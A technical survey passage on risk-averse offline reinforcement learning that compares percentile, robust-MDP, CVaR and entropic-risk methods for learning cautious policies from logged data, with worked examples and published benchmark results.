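F estimates the mean over models, not a percentile. Maximising it works for the percentile criterion only because a large log makes the posterior narrow, which brings the mean close to the VaR. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues guarantee that the policy that maximises F has a VaR within order 1/√(δN*) of the best possible, where N* is the smallest number of times the log contains any action in any state.

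This guarantee is weakest where caution matters most. In the fast and slow example, N* is 4. With only one step, F is the posterior mean, so maximising it selects fast, although slow has the higher VaR at 0.05. The guarantee would be similarly uninformative for a sepsis log with a few rare treatments, however many patients the log contained.

### Robust MDPs and ambiguity sets

The usual substitute is a robust MDP. The analyst builds an ambiguity set 𝒫, which is a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and looks for the policy with the best worst case in it:

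$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal P}V(\pi,M)$$

If the true model is in the set, the policy's true value cannot be lower than this worst case. The worst case is therefore a valid guarantee at level δ, and it cannot exceed the best VaR.

The set of models used for the worst case has to exclude some models. A Dirichlet posterior rules out no list of transition probabilities, so the worst of all possible models sends every action to the worst state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the criterion "useless" in that form. They describe a proposal by Bertuccelli and colleagues (2012) to take the worst case over a limited number of models placed around the posterior mean, farther from it where the posterior variance is larger. More often, analysts use a credible region, which contains all transition probabilities within a certain distance of their posterior mean.

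Robust MDPs are also NP-hard for arbitrary sets. They become tractable if the set is rectangular, which means that it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s,a) for each state and action, and the worst case in one place does not restrict the worst case in another. Dynamic programming then works. Starting from any values v, it repeats the following update in every state until the values stop changing:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

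Rectangularity makes the result more cautious. In the two-state example, a rectangular set that allows A to fail in either state also contains a model in which A fails in both. Choosing A twice is worth −40 in that model, but at least −10 in every model in the posterior.

To cover all states and actions together with probability 1 − δ, analysts commonly build each set at level δ/(SA), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. In the example, this level is 0.10/4 = 0.025. Both of action A's failures then stay in the set, so the robust policy chooses B twice, for a guarantee of 12. A set that excluded A's failure in the first state but kept it in the second would still contain 18 of the 20 models and would lead to the best plan, worth 16. But the operator would have to know in advance where to use the permitted 10%.

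Several groups have tried to reduce this conservatism, which *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) describes as the usual result of robust MDPs. Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show that an ambiguity set can support the same guarantee without being a confidence region, and use the posterior to adjust the set's size and position. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, take the worst case over probability distributions of the unknown parameters instead of over the parameters themselves, and allow only distributions that agree with what the analyst already knows. They prove that this reduces to a standard robust MDP, solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions.

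Behzadian and colleagues change the shape of the set. They define its span as the largest difference in expected outcome between any two lists of transition probabilities in it, with each next state counted at its reward plus discounted value. The robust guarantee is then below the best VaR by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. With the sepsis discount factor of 0.999, that means multiplying the span by 1,000, so the bound says little unless the span is tiny. Still, it shows that what matters is the set's width in the direction that affects value, and not its volume. Their algorithm has four steps:

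1. Solve the model with the posterior mean transitions to get approximate values for the states.
2. Find the smallest unweighted set that contains the true model with the required probability.
3. Choose weights that make the set narrow in the direction of those values.
4. Recalculate the set's size with the new weights.

### An action with three outcomes

Behzadian et al. and Lobo et al. illustrate the problem with the same example. A single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10,10,1), with means of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. The tail level δ is 0.2.

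The two good outcomes have the same reward, so the action's value depends only on the probability q of the bad one. That value is 0.25 − 1.25q. Since q has a Beta(1,20) distribution, the probability that q exceeds t is (1 − t)²⁰. Setting this to 0.2 gives t = 0.077, so the exact VaR is 0.153.

Lobo and colleagues constructed an unweighted credible region from 100 posterior samples. It contains every list of probabilities whose absolute differences from the mean add up to at most 0.277. The worst model in the region gives the bad outcome a probability of about 0.18, which yields a guarantee of 0.025. They report the VaR as 0.17, slightly above the exact value of 0.153, but the conclusion stands because both are far higher than 0.025. The table also shows the posterior probability that each guarantee holds.

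| Method | Guaranteed value | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted region, Behzadian and colleagues | −0.06 | 99.7% |
| Unweighted region, Lobo and colleagues | 0.025 | 98% |
| Exact VaR | 0.153 | 80% |
| Weighted region, Behzadian and colleagues | 0.16 | 78% |
| VaR as printed by Lobo and colleagues | 0.17 | 73% |

The operator asked for 80% confidence, but the unweighted regions give 98% or more, with a much lower guarantee. They are too large because they must contain 80% of the posterior in every direction, including shifts of probability between the two good outcomes, which do not affect the value. The weighted region removes nearly all of this excess size. Its guarantee is slightly too high, probably because of rounding or because Behzadian and colleagues fitted the region to random samples.

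### The VaR Bellman operator

Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set at all. Their update, the VaR Bellman operator, has the same form as the robust one, but a VaR over the posterior takes the place of the minimum over a set:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\;\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]\Big]$$

The tilde marks transition probabilities drawn from the posterior. Each update shrinks the largest difference between any two lists of values by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates always converge to the same values. The algorithm works as follows:

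1. Draw M models from the posterior and set all values to zero.
2. For each state and action, calculate the expected reward plus discounted next value in each sampled model.
3. Take the α-quantile of these M numbers.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest quantile, and make that quantile the state's new value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values hardly change.

If the posterior is close to normal, the quantile in step 3 is the mean minus z_{1−α} standard deviations, so the samples don't need to be sorted.

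As the two-state example showed, using the overall tail level in every state can produce a false guarantee. Lobo and colleagues therefore set α = δ/S. For a given deterministic policy, the updates converge to values v̂. In each state s, the probability that the true transitions give a one-step result below v̂(s) is at most δ/S, so the probability that this happens in at least one of the S states is at most δ.

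If it happens in none of them, one update with the true transitions leaves every value at v̂ or higher. A second update starts from values at least as high, so it cannot bring them below v̂ either, and neither can any later update. These updates converge to the policy's true values, which are therefore at least v̂ in every state. Averaging v̂ over the starting states gives a lower bound on the policy's VaR at level δ, and the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest bound.

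In the two-state example, α becomes 0.10/2 = 0.05. A's VaR at this level is −20 in each state, so the algorithm chooses B in both states and guarantees 12. This guarantee is valid but 4 below the best possible. The proof covers every state at once, although the percentile criterion concerns only the value from the starting states. The proof also ignores that A fails in different models in the two states. Lobo and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it ignores such correlations between states.

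A large number of states also makes α very small, which puts the α-quantile far into the tail. With 752 states and δ = 0.05, α is about 0.00007. By the counting argument for the lowest draw, bounding that quantile with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 sampled models, and its value would depend heavily on the prior.

### How much larger a credible region is

The VaR update is equivalent to a robust update whose ambiguity set contains, for each state and action, every list of probabilities with an expected outcome of at least the VaR. This set depends on the current values v and protects only against errors that lower them, whereas a credible region is fixed before the values are known and so has to protect against errors in all directions.

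Lobo and colleagues calculate the difference for large logs, where the posterior is approximately normal. Combining the VaR sets for all possible values gives an ellipsoid with a radius of z_{1−α} standard deviations. Any credible region at the same level must extend further than this in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{z_{1-\alpha}}$$

The numerator is the square root of a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a normal draw's squared distance from its centre in S − 1 dimensions. In many dimensions, nearly all draws lie far from the centre, so a region containing 95% of them must be wide. At α = 0.05, the factor is about 1.9 for 5 states, 5.0 for 50 and 17 for 752.

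The number of states affects the VaR method much less. In the large-log limit, its guarantee falls short of the best VaR by at most

$$\frac{2\,z_{1-\delta/S}\,\sigma_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N}$$

where N is the size of the log and σ_max measures the largest uncertainty about any one-step result. At δ = 0.05, going from 5 to 50 states raises the normal quantile only from 2.33 to 3.09. These comparisons assume that the log contains many observations of every action in every state, and a hospital log does not.

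### Tests on a river, a warehouse and a pest

Lobo and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems. In Riverswim, an agent with two actions tries to reach the far end of a river with five positions. In Inventory, a shop with 30 possible stock levels decides how much to buy. In Population, a farmer chooses among five control measures for a pest with 50 possible population levels. Population-Small is the same problem with fewer sampled models.

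For each problem, they computed a posterior from a log and drew one group of models for training and another for testing. Each training run used a random 80% of the first group. They measured the δ-percentile of each policy's value across the test models. The results for δ = 0.05 are averages over nine or ten runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Riverswim | Inventory | Population-Small | Population |
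|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 68.5 | 457.95 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| VaR, normal approximation | 67.3 | 452.78 | −4,005 | −4,570 |
| Credible region, unweighted L1 | 67.3 | 369.67 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454.10 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.60 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding bound | 51.5 | 0.00 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

In an L1 region, distance is the sum of absolute differences. The soft-robust method maximises the mean over models, and the Hoeffding method builds its ambiguity set from a general inequality instead of the posterior.

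VaR clearly beats the unweighted region in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Riverswim, the gap of 1.3 is well within the reported uncertainty of about 5. Weighting the region recovers most of the loss in Inventory but not in the two Population problems. The Hoeffding policy earns nothing in Inventory.

The soft-robust method did slightly better than VaR in Inventory even at δ = 0.05, and its advantage grew at milder levels. At δ = 0.15 it scored 115 in Riverswim, against 84 for VaR and 92 for the normal approximation. At δ = 0.3 it had the best percentile in all four problems, with 165 against 100 for VaR in Riverswim and −1,565 against −1,850 in Population. Maximising the mean therefore gave a better 30th percentile in these problems than optimising the percentile itself. Similarly, in the EvC tests the mean did at least as well as tail measures at level 0.25. Lobo and colleagues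 suggest that averaging suits cases that call for less robustness, but note that the soft-robust method gives no probabilistic guarantee.

Most training runs used only 80 models, and those for Population used 800. With δ = 0.05 and α = δ/S, the quantile in step 3 would be the lowest sampled value in all of these problems. That estimate is too crude to support the theoretical guarantee. The test models also came from the same posterior as the training models. The experiments therefore measure how well each method optimises a percentile of a given posterior, and do not test whether the posterior describes the true environment.

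### k-of-N and CVaR over models

Replacing the percentile with an average over the bad models makes the problem easier. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a family of objectives, due to Chen and Bowling (2012), that weight the quantiles of the posterior value distribution:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q_u\big(V(\pi,M)\big)\,du$$

The weighting function w determines the criterion. Chen and Bowling show that, within limits on episode length, the problem is tractable if w never increases as u goes from the worst models to the best and is reasonably smooth apart from a finite number of jumps. The mean and CVaR satisfy this condition. The percentile criterion does not, since it puts all its weight on the quantile at δ and none on the worse models.

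Their k-of-N objective draws N models from the posterior, keeps the k in which the policy does worst, and picks one of these at random. The policy's score is its expected value under this procedure. If k/N equals the tail level and N is large, the score is close to the CVaR. The score gets closer to the worst case as N grows with k fixed at 1. The table compares four criteria on the fast and slow actions.

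| Criterion | Weight on the quantiles | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 1-of-20 | 20 at the bottom, 7.5 at 0.05, falling to 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 20 up to 0.05, then 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| VaR at 0.05 | all at 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Chen and Bowling find the best policy by treating the procedure as a game between the operator, who chooses the policy, and an opponent, who chooses the k worst models. They solve this game with counterfactual regret minimisation, an iterative method for games in which players have hidden information.

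If only the rewards are uncertain, the computation needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the length of the episode. If the transitions are also uncertain, it can grow exponentially, because the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Earlier transitions are evidence about which model is true, and a policy that remembers them can adapt. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are roughly 50 billion histories to consider. Delage and Mannor's approximation and the VaR algorithm avoid this growth by considering only policies that depend on the current state alone.

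### Soft-robust objectives

The term "soft-robust" covers methods that replace the worst model with some kind of average over models. The simplest is the plain mean used in the experiments above. Another option is to mix the mean with the CVaR:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi,M)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta\big[V(\pi,M)\big]$$

The weight λ determines how much caution counts in the score. At δ = 0.05, slow scores higher than fast when λ is above about 0.45. An operator who finds it hard to justify a particular λ can calculate this threshold and decide only whether λ should be above or below it.

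Even the mean return over the plausible models cannot be optimised correctly by averaging their transition tables and solving the resulting MDP, because the true model stays the same throughout an episode and its differences from the average compound. Delage and Mannor's second-order term corrects for this. In practice, an operator can draw a few hundred models and improve a policy step by step, using at each step the models in which the policy currently does worst. This finds a good policy but not necessarily the best one.

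Lobo and colleagues suggest a CVaR version of their update as future work. CVaR is never higher than VaR, so the guarantee would remain valid at the same α. CVaR is also easier to handle mathematically when errors in different states are correlated. But the guarantee would be even lower, because the update would still apply caution separately in every state.

An operator can use EvC to compare the policies from the VaR algorithm, a robust MDP and a soft-robust method, instead of relying on their built-in guarantees. EvC scores each policy by the VaR of its whole value, which avoids the looser bound that results from adding up caution over states. In the test results of Lobo and colleagues, choosing by VaR would have selected one of the two VaR methods in three of the four problems at δ = 0.05 and the soft-robust policy in all four at δ = 0.3.

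## How can a policy be cautious about both ignorance and chance?

The methods for the percentile criterion average over chance within each model, so they guard against a wrong model but not against bad luck. A policy can guard against both if the operator applies a risk measure at two levels:

$$\max_\pi\;\rho_{\text{models}}\Big(\rho_{\text{chance}}\big(G\mid M\big)\Big)$$

The inner measure summarises the returns within one model, and the outer measure summarises the results across models. The percentile criterion uses the mean as its inner measure and VaR as its outer measure, while much risk-averse reinforcement learning uses CVaR as the inner measure and has no outer one. Simulation is enough to score a given policy on any of these objectives. Finding the best policy is harder, because dynamic programming needs an objective that splits into one problem per step, and CVaR does not split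 that way.

### A plan that is later abandoned

Suppose an episode starts with a fair coin toss. After heads, the episode ends with a return of 20. After tails, the operator chooses between a certain return of 4 and a gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The operator wants the highest CVaR at α = 0.5.

Before the toss, the worst half of episodes are those where the coin lands tails. The gamble averages 5 in those episodes, so a plan to gamble has a CVaR of 5, while a plan to take the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4. But once the coin has landed tails, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is 0, so an operator who applies the same measure to the rest of the episode abandons the plan to gamble and takes the 4. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) call this problem time inconsistency in *One Risk to Rule Them All*.

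To stick to the plan, the operator would have to change the tail level after the toss. Every outcome after tails belongs to the worst half, so the right level there is 1, which means maximising the mean. A policy that maximises static CVaR (CVaR of the whole return) therefore has to keep track of more than the current state. Hau and colleagues point out that the usual remedy adds a continuous variable to the state, which requires much more computation.

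Nested or dynamic risk avoids the extra variable by applying the measure again at each step:

$$v_t(s)=\max_a\;\rho\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,v_{t+1}(S')\big)$$

In the example, the state after tails is worth 4 and the state after heads is worth 20, so the nested CVaR at the start is 4. Dynamic programming works again, and the operator never has a reason to change the plan. But the objective is now different, and it leads the operator to choose a plan with a static CVaR of 4 over one with a static CVaR of 5.

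Nested CVaR is often more cautious than static CVaR at the same level, but not always. Suppose tails now brings a sure loss of 50, while heads brings a loss of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is −55. The nested CVaR is −50, because it first averages the loss of 100 with better outcomes after heads, which makes heads score better than tails, and then counts only tails. An operator therefore can't treat a nested score as a guarantee about the worst half of episodes. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that nested risk is hard to interpret, and they evaluate their own nested method with static CVaR.

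### Entropic risk at both levels

The entropic risk measure has no such conflict between static and nested risk. It depends on the mean of exp(−θG), and any reward already received multiplies that quantity by the same factor whatever happens next. Past rewards therefore cannot change which action is best now. The measure also satisfies a tower property:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)=\mathrm{ERM}_\theta\big(\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G\mid M)\big)$$

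Applying the entropic risk measure first to chance and then to ignorance gives the same result as applying it once to returns that vary for both reasons. VaR, CVaR and EVaR lack this property. Hau and colleagues use this property in their method, RASR.

Discounting adds a complication, because the entropic measure depends on the scale of rewards. Multiplying a reward by c has the same effect as multiplying the risk aversion by c and then rescaling the result. A reward at step t counts for γᵗ times as much as one at the start, so RASR uses a risk aversion of θγᵗ at that step:

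$$v_t(s)=\max_a\;\mathrm{ERM}_{\theta\gamma^t}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v_{t+1}(S')\big],\qquad S'\sim\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a)$$

where P̄ contains the posterior mean of each transition probability. The best policy can therefore change over time even when the state does not. With θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, an operator who is offered the sure 4 or the gamble would take the 4 at the first two steps and the gamble from the third step onwards. In long problems, RASR switches to the ordinary risk-neutral policy after a chosen number of steps, when little risk aversion remains.

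To maximise EVaR, RASR solves the entropic problem for a range of values of θ and keeps the best result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns run from 0 to 100, and 77 values of θ are enough to come within 1 of the best EVaR at α = 0.01.

Hau and colleagues tested RASR on versions of the river, pest and inventory problems. The table gives the EVaR at α = 0.01 for some of the methods they compared.

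| Method | River | Pest | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic risk with a constant θ | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| CVaR in the average model, chance only | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Percentile criterion, Behzadian and colleagues | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |

The percentile method beat the risk-neutral one in the river problem but did much worse in the pest problem, where the model uncertainty is large but has little effect on the return. RASR did best or tied for best in all three problems. However, the comparison favours RASR because the tests used the measure that RASR maximises and generated model uncertainty in the way that RASR assumes.

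### If the true model stays the same

RASR assumes that a new model is drawn from the posterior at every step, independently of earlier draws. Hau and colleagues chose this assumption because it makes the problem easier to solve, and leave the case of one fixed model to future work. Under this assumption, only the average probability of each transition matters, so P̄ can replace the whole posterior.

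RASR gives a well-tested action and a poorly tested one the same score if they have the same average. For example, the failure rate of the action fast has a Beta(1,5) posterior with a mean of 1/6. An action with a Beta(100,500) posterior has the same mean, so it would get the same score despite having about a hundred times as much evidence behind it.

The difference matters when an episode repeats an action. Suppose an episode takes the action fast ten times, and the return is the number of successes.

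| | New model at each try | One fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean successes | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Variance | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Probability of five or more failures | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

As with the two coin policies, the uncertainty averages out only if each try uses a newly drawn model. If one fixed model is true, RASR's calculation would make fast look much safer than it is.

The tower property still holds for a fixed model, so an operator can score a list of candidate policies correctly by simulating whole episodes in each sampled model. But step-by-step search fails because the current state does not record the evidence from earlier transitions.

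### Making the posterior part of the state

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, add the evidence to the state. Their policy chooses an action from the current state s and the current posterior b, and Bayes' rule updates b after every transition. In terms of rewards, the best value satisfies

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\;\rho_{M\sim b}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r+V_{t+1}(s',b')\mid M\big]\Big)$$

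where b′ is the updated posterior. The risk measure covers the uncertainty about the model, and the expectation inside it averages over chance. This formulation is therefore cautious about ignorance only, unless the operator replaces the expectation with a second risk measure.

The operator computes the policy before deployment, but the policy can respond to what happens afterwards. Each success with fast adds one to the second parameter of its posterior. After five more successes in a row, fast's CVaR at 0.05 rises from 0.458 to 0.674, above slow's 0.654. The policy can switch to fast at that point only if its input includes the posterior as well as the state.

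The difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible posteriors. Lin and colleagues represent the value as the best of a set of functions. The number of functions grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so they derive an approximation that keeps it constant. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2025) extends the approach to problems without a fixed end. Its algorithm solves the problem for a limited set of posteriors, calculates upper and lower bounds on the best value, and adds posteriors until the bounds are close. The algorithm requires a finite list of possible models, so the analyst must first replace a Dirichlet posterior with such a list.

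### How large the penalty is

Wang and Zhou simplify the problem by holding the posterior fixed, and then calculate how far the cautious value differs from the true one. Let N_s be the number of times the log contains the policy's action in state s. Let e_s be the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √N_s, which is the standard error of the estimated next value. For a large log, in this report's notation,

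$$V_{\text{cautious}}\approx V-\gamma\,(I-\gamma T)^{-1}\big(\kappa_\alpha e+\text{noise}\big),\qquad \kappa_\alpha=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The noise comes from the luck of the log and averages zero. On average, then, the cautious value equals the true value minus a penalty. The multiplier κ is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 2.06 at α = 0.05.

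The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ adds up the penalties along the episode, which can make the total much larger than the uncertainty justifies. Suppose an episode passes through 20 different states, each with a standard error of 0.01, and ignore discounting. At α = 0.05 the penalties add up to 0.41. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the whole value is 0.045. The CVaR of that value across fixed models would then be 0.09 below the mean. The two calculations agree only if the errors are perfectly correlated, for example because the episode visits one state 20 times.

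In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) find the same 1/√N rate when a posterior quantile replaces CVaR. Raising the quantile moves the value from pessimistic to optimistic. Their agent keeps collecting data, so they start with a low quantile and raise it over time to encourage exploration, a reason that doesn't apply to an operator with a fixed log.

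### 1R2R

These methods need a table of states or a small set of models. For robots and other systems with continuous states, Rigter and colleagues developed 1R2R, which uses one risk measure for both ignorance and chance. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state and reward, and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Start from a state in the log, let the current policy choose an action, and draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
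3. Rank the candidates by their estimated value, shift probability towards the worst ones, and draw the next state from the reweighted list.
4. Continue for one or five steps and store the simulated transitions.
5. Update the policy and the value estimates on an equal mix of real and simulated transitions, then return to step 2.

With CVaR at level 0.5, step 3 draws only from the worst five candidates. At level 0.9, it discards only the best one, but the effect compounds. Over 50 steps, it can make a bad run up to 190 times as likely, about as much as a static CVaR at level 0.005 would allow. The real transitions in step 5 reduce this effect.

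The candidates differ because the networks disagree and because each network predicts a spread of outcomes. If both sources are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_E for ignorance and σ_A for chance, the penalty is proportional to the combined standard deviation, √(σ_E² + σ_A²). The method therefore penalises ignorance less in noisy environments. If σ_E is 3, for example, ignorance raises the combined standard deviation from 0 to 3 in a deterministic environment, but only from 4 to 5 where σ_A is 4. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate levels of caution for the two sources as future work. Like RASR, 1R2R draws from the averaged model anew at each step.

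In experiments published in 2022, Rigter and colleagues first tested 1R2R on twelve deterministic datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark with simulated robots, and measured average returns. 1R2R beat most earlier methods and was competitive with the best risk-neutral ones. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several datasets. These environments involve no chance, so the benefit must have come from caution about ignorance.

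The next two test environments involve chance. In the first, an agent has to exchange one currency for another before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the second, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Method | Currency: CVaR at 0.1 | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR at 0.1 | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
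| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

RAMBO is pessimistic about the model but neutral towards chance. CODAC and O-RAAC are risk-averse but do not learn a model. In the currency task, 1R2R did nearly as well with a single network as with the full ensemble, so most of the gain there came from caution about chance. RAMBO had a high mean but a poor tail in that task. In the HIV task, it did almost as well as 1R2R on both mean and tail.

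On walking and hopping robots pushed by random forces, 1R2R did best overall when the log came from a half-trained policy or from that policy's training. It did badly on logs that mixed data from a half-trained policy and an expert. On the mixed log for the walking robot under strong forces, it scored 10.8, while TD3+BC, a simple risk-neutral method that stays close to the logged actions, scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also tuned 1R2R and most of its competitors separately for each dataset by running them in the real environment.

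### O-RAAC

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) objects that learned models are expensive to compute with and that their errors compound over many steps. Several methods therefore learn the distribution of returns directly from the logged transitions. The first for offline data was O-RAAC, which Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built from three neural networks:

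- The critic estimates every quantile of the return that follows a given state and action, which is enough to calculate the CVaR.
- The imitator learns to produce actions like those in the log.
- The actor adds a limited adjustment to the imitator's action in order to raise the CVaR.

The critic represents chance but not ignorance, so it would give fast a CVaR of 1, like the best-fitting model. Only the imitator guards against thin data, by keeping the policy close to actions in the log.

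Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots and added rare random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. The table gives the CVaR at 0.1 for logs from half-trained policies.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC | 214 | 751 | 1,416 |
| O-RAAC without the imitator | −55 | 55 | 71 |
| BEAR, risk-neutral | 15 | 517 | 1,252 |
| Behaviour policy | 9 | −56 | 674 |

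O-RAAC had better tail returns than BEAR, with little loss in average return. Without the imitator, its performance collapsed even though it was still maximising CVaR, so caution about chance was of little use without some protection against ignorance.

### RAMAC

The adjustment in O-RAAC can itself lead away from the data. If the logged actions form a narrow band, even a small change to an action near the edge can fall outside it. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, train one policy to imitate and to avoid risk at the same time, by minimising

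$$L_{\text{imitation}}-\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

where Z is the critic's return distribution and η sets the weight on caution. Their main version uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. It can represent several separate groups of good actions, which suits logs from a mixture of policies.

How closely one policy imitates another matters more for the tail than for the mean. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most d in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of actions), the CVaR at level α of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most d/α. At α = 0.1, a total variation of 0.05 can therefore change the CVaR by as much as 0.5.

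The method was tested on robots with rare penalties like those in the O-RAAC experiments. "Mixed" logs combine data from a half-trained policy and an expert, and "replay" logs come from training a policy halfway. FQL is a strong risk-neutral method. The table gives the CVaR at 0.1.

| Log | O-RAAC | FQL | RAMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 743 | 754 | 805 |
| Walker, mixed | 359 | 468 | 573 |
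| Hopper, mixed | 375 | −9 | 801 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −34 | 225 | 279 |
| Walker, replay | −204 | 5 | 145 |
| Hopper, replay | −129 | −62 | −8 |

RAMAC also had the highest mean on all six logs. On the mixed logs, about 1% of its actions were far from any logged action in a similar state, compared with 6% to 29% for O-RAAC. Each CVaR was estimated from only 50 episodes, so it depends on about the five worst. CODAC had the best tail in the currency task but a CVaR below zero on all of these logs. Such reversals suggest that the tasks and the tuning affect the rankings at least as much as the methods do.

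RAMAC's critic has the same blind spot as O-RAAC's. It estimates chance from the log and does not represent how uncertain that estimate is.

### ERSAC

ERSAC, the method in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, takes the opposite approach and is cautious only about ignorance. It is neutral towards chance because it uses ordinary expected values. It builds on SAC-N, which trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate for each action separately.

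Taking the minimum action by action can combine estimates that no single network gives. Suppose one network values actions A and B at 10 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 10. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability is worth 6 according to both networks, but SAC-N would value it at 2. ERSAC replaces the separate minima with a set of joint estimates for all the actions in a state. One version uses every weighted average of the networks' estimates, which gives the correct 6. Another uses an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimates, and its worst case for a policy π is

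$$\hat\mu^\top\pi-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\hat\Sigma\,\pi}$$

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance of the estimates and Υ is the ellipsoid's radius. The formula resembles the VaR for normally distributed rewards, but the ellipsoid is larger than one policy needs, for the same reason as a credible region. With 18 actions and normal estimates, Υ is 5.1, whereas a 90% lower bound for one given policy needs only 1.28. ERSAC also takes the worst case at every step, so its caution accumulates along the episode.

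The 2026 experiments measured average returns, not tails. The table gives the results for the smallest logs, averaged over behaviour policies with three attitudes to risk. A score of 100 corresponds to a near-optimal reference policy.

| Task | SAC-N | Weighted averages | Ellipsoid (90%) | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| Riverswim | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
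| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

The ellipsoid did best on all four, with the largest gain in LunarLander. With ten times as much data, the methods were within 4 points of each other everywhere except LunarLander, where SAC-N scored 93 and the ellipsoid 101. Another version replaces the ensemble with a single network and generates varied estimates from random inputs. It matched the ellipsoid's 97 on the smallest LunarLander log with much less computation. But on the smallest machine replacement and CartPole logs, every method did worse than the policy that produced the data.

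## How is tail performance estimated from the logs without a model?

The methods for learning a cautious policy all evaluate it using something learned from the log, such as a transition model, an ensemble or a critic, and any errors in it carry over into the estimated tail. Importance sampling uses the logged returns directly. It gives an episode more weight if the target policy was more likely than the behaviour policy to produce it, and less weight if it was less likely.

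Importance sampling estimates the distribution of a policy's returns in the one true environment, where returns vary only by chance, whereas EvC and the percentile criterion measure how the policy's value varies across plausible environments. Confidence bounds on the importance sampling estimates account for the limited data.

### Weights that correct the mean

Suppose the log contains n episodes and episode i has return Gᵢ. Its importance weight is the probability of its actions under the target policy π, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy β:

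$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(A_t\mid S_t)}{\beta(A_t\mid S_t)}$$

For example, if the target policy takes the two actions of an episode with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, the weight is (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 2. Transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the calculation needs no model of the environment.

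The average of wᵢGᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. An episode that is twice as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy is expected to appear in the log half as often as it would under the target policy, so its weight of 2 corrects the difference.

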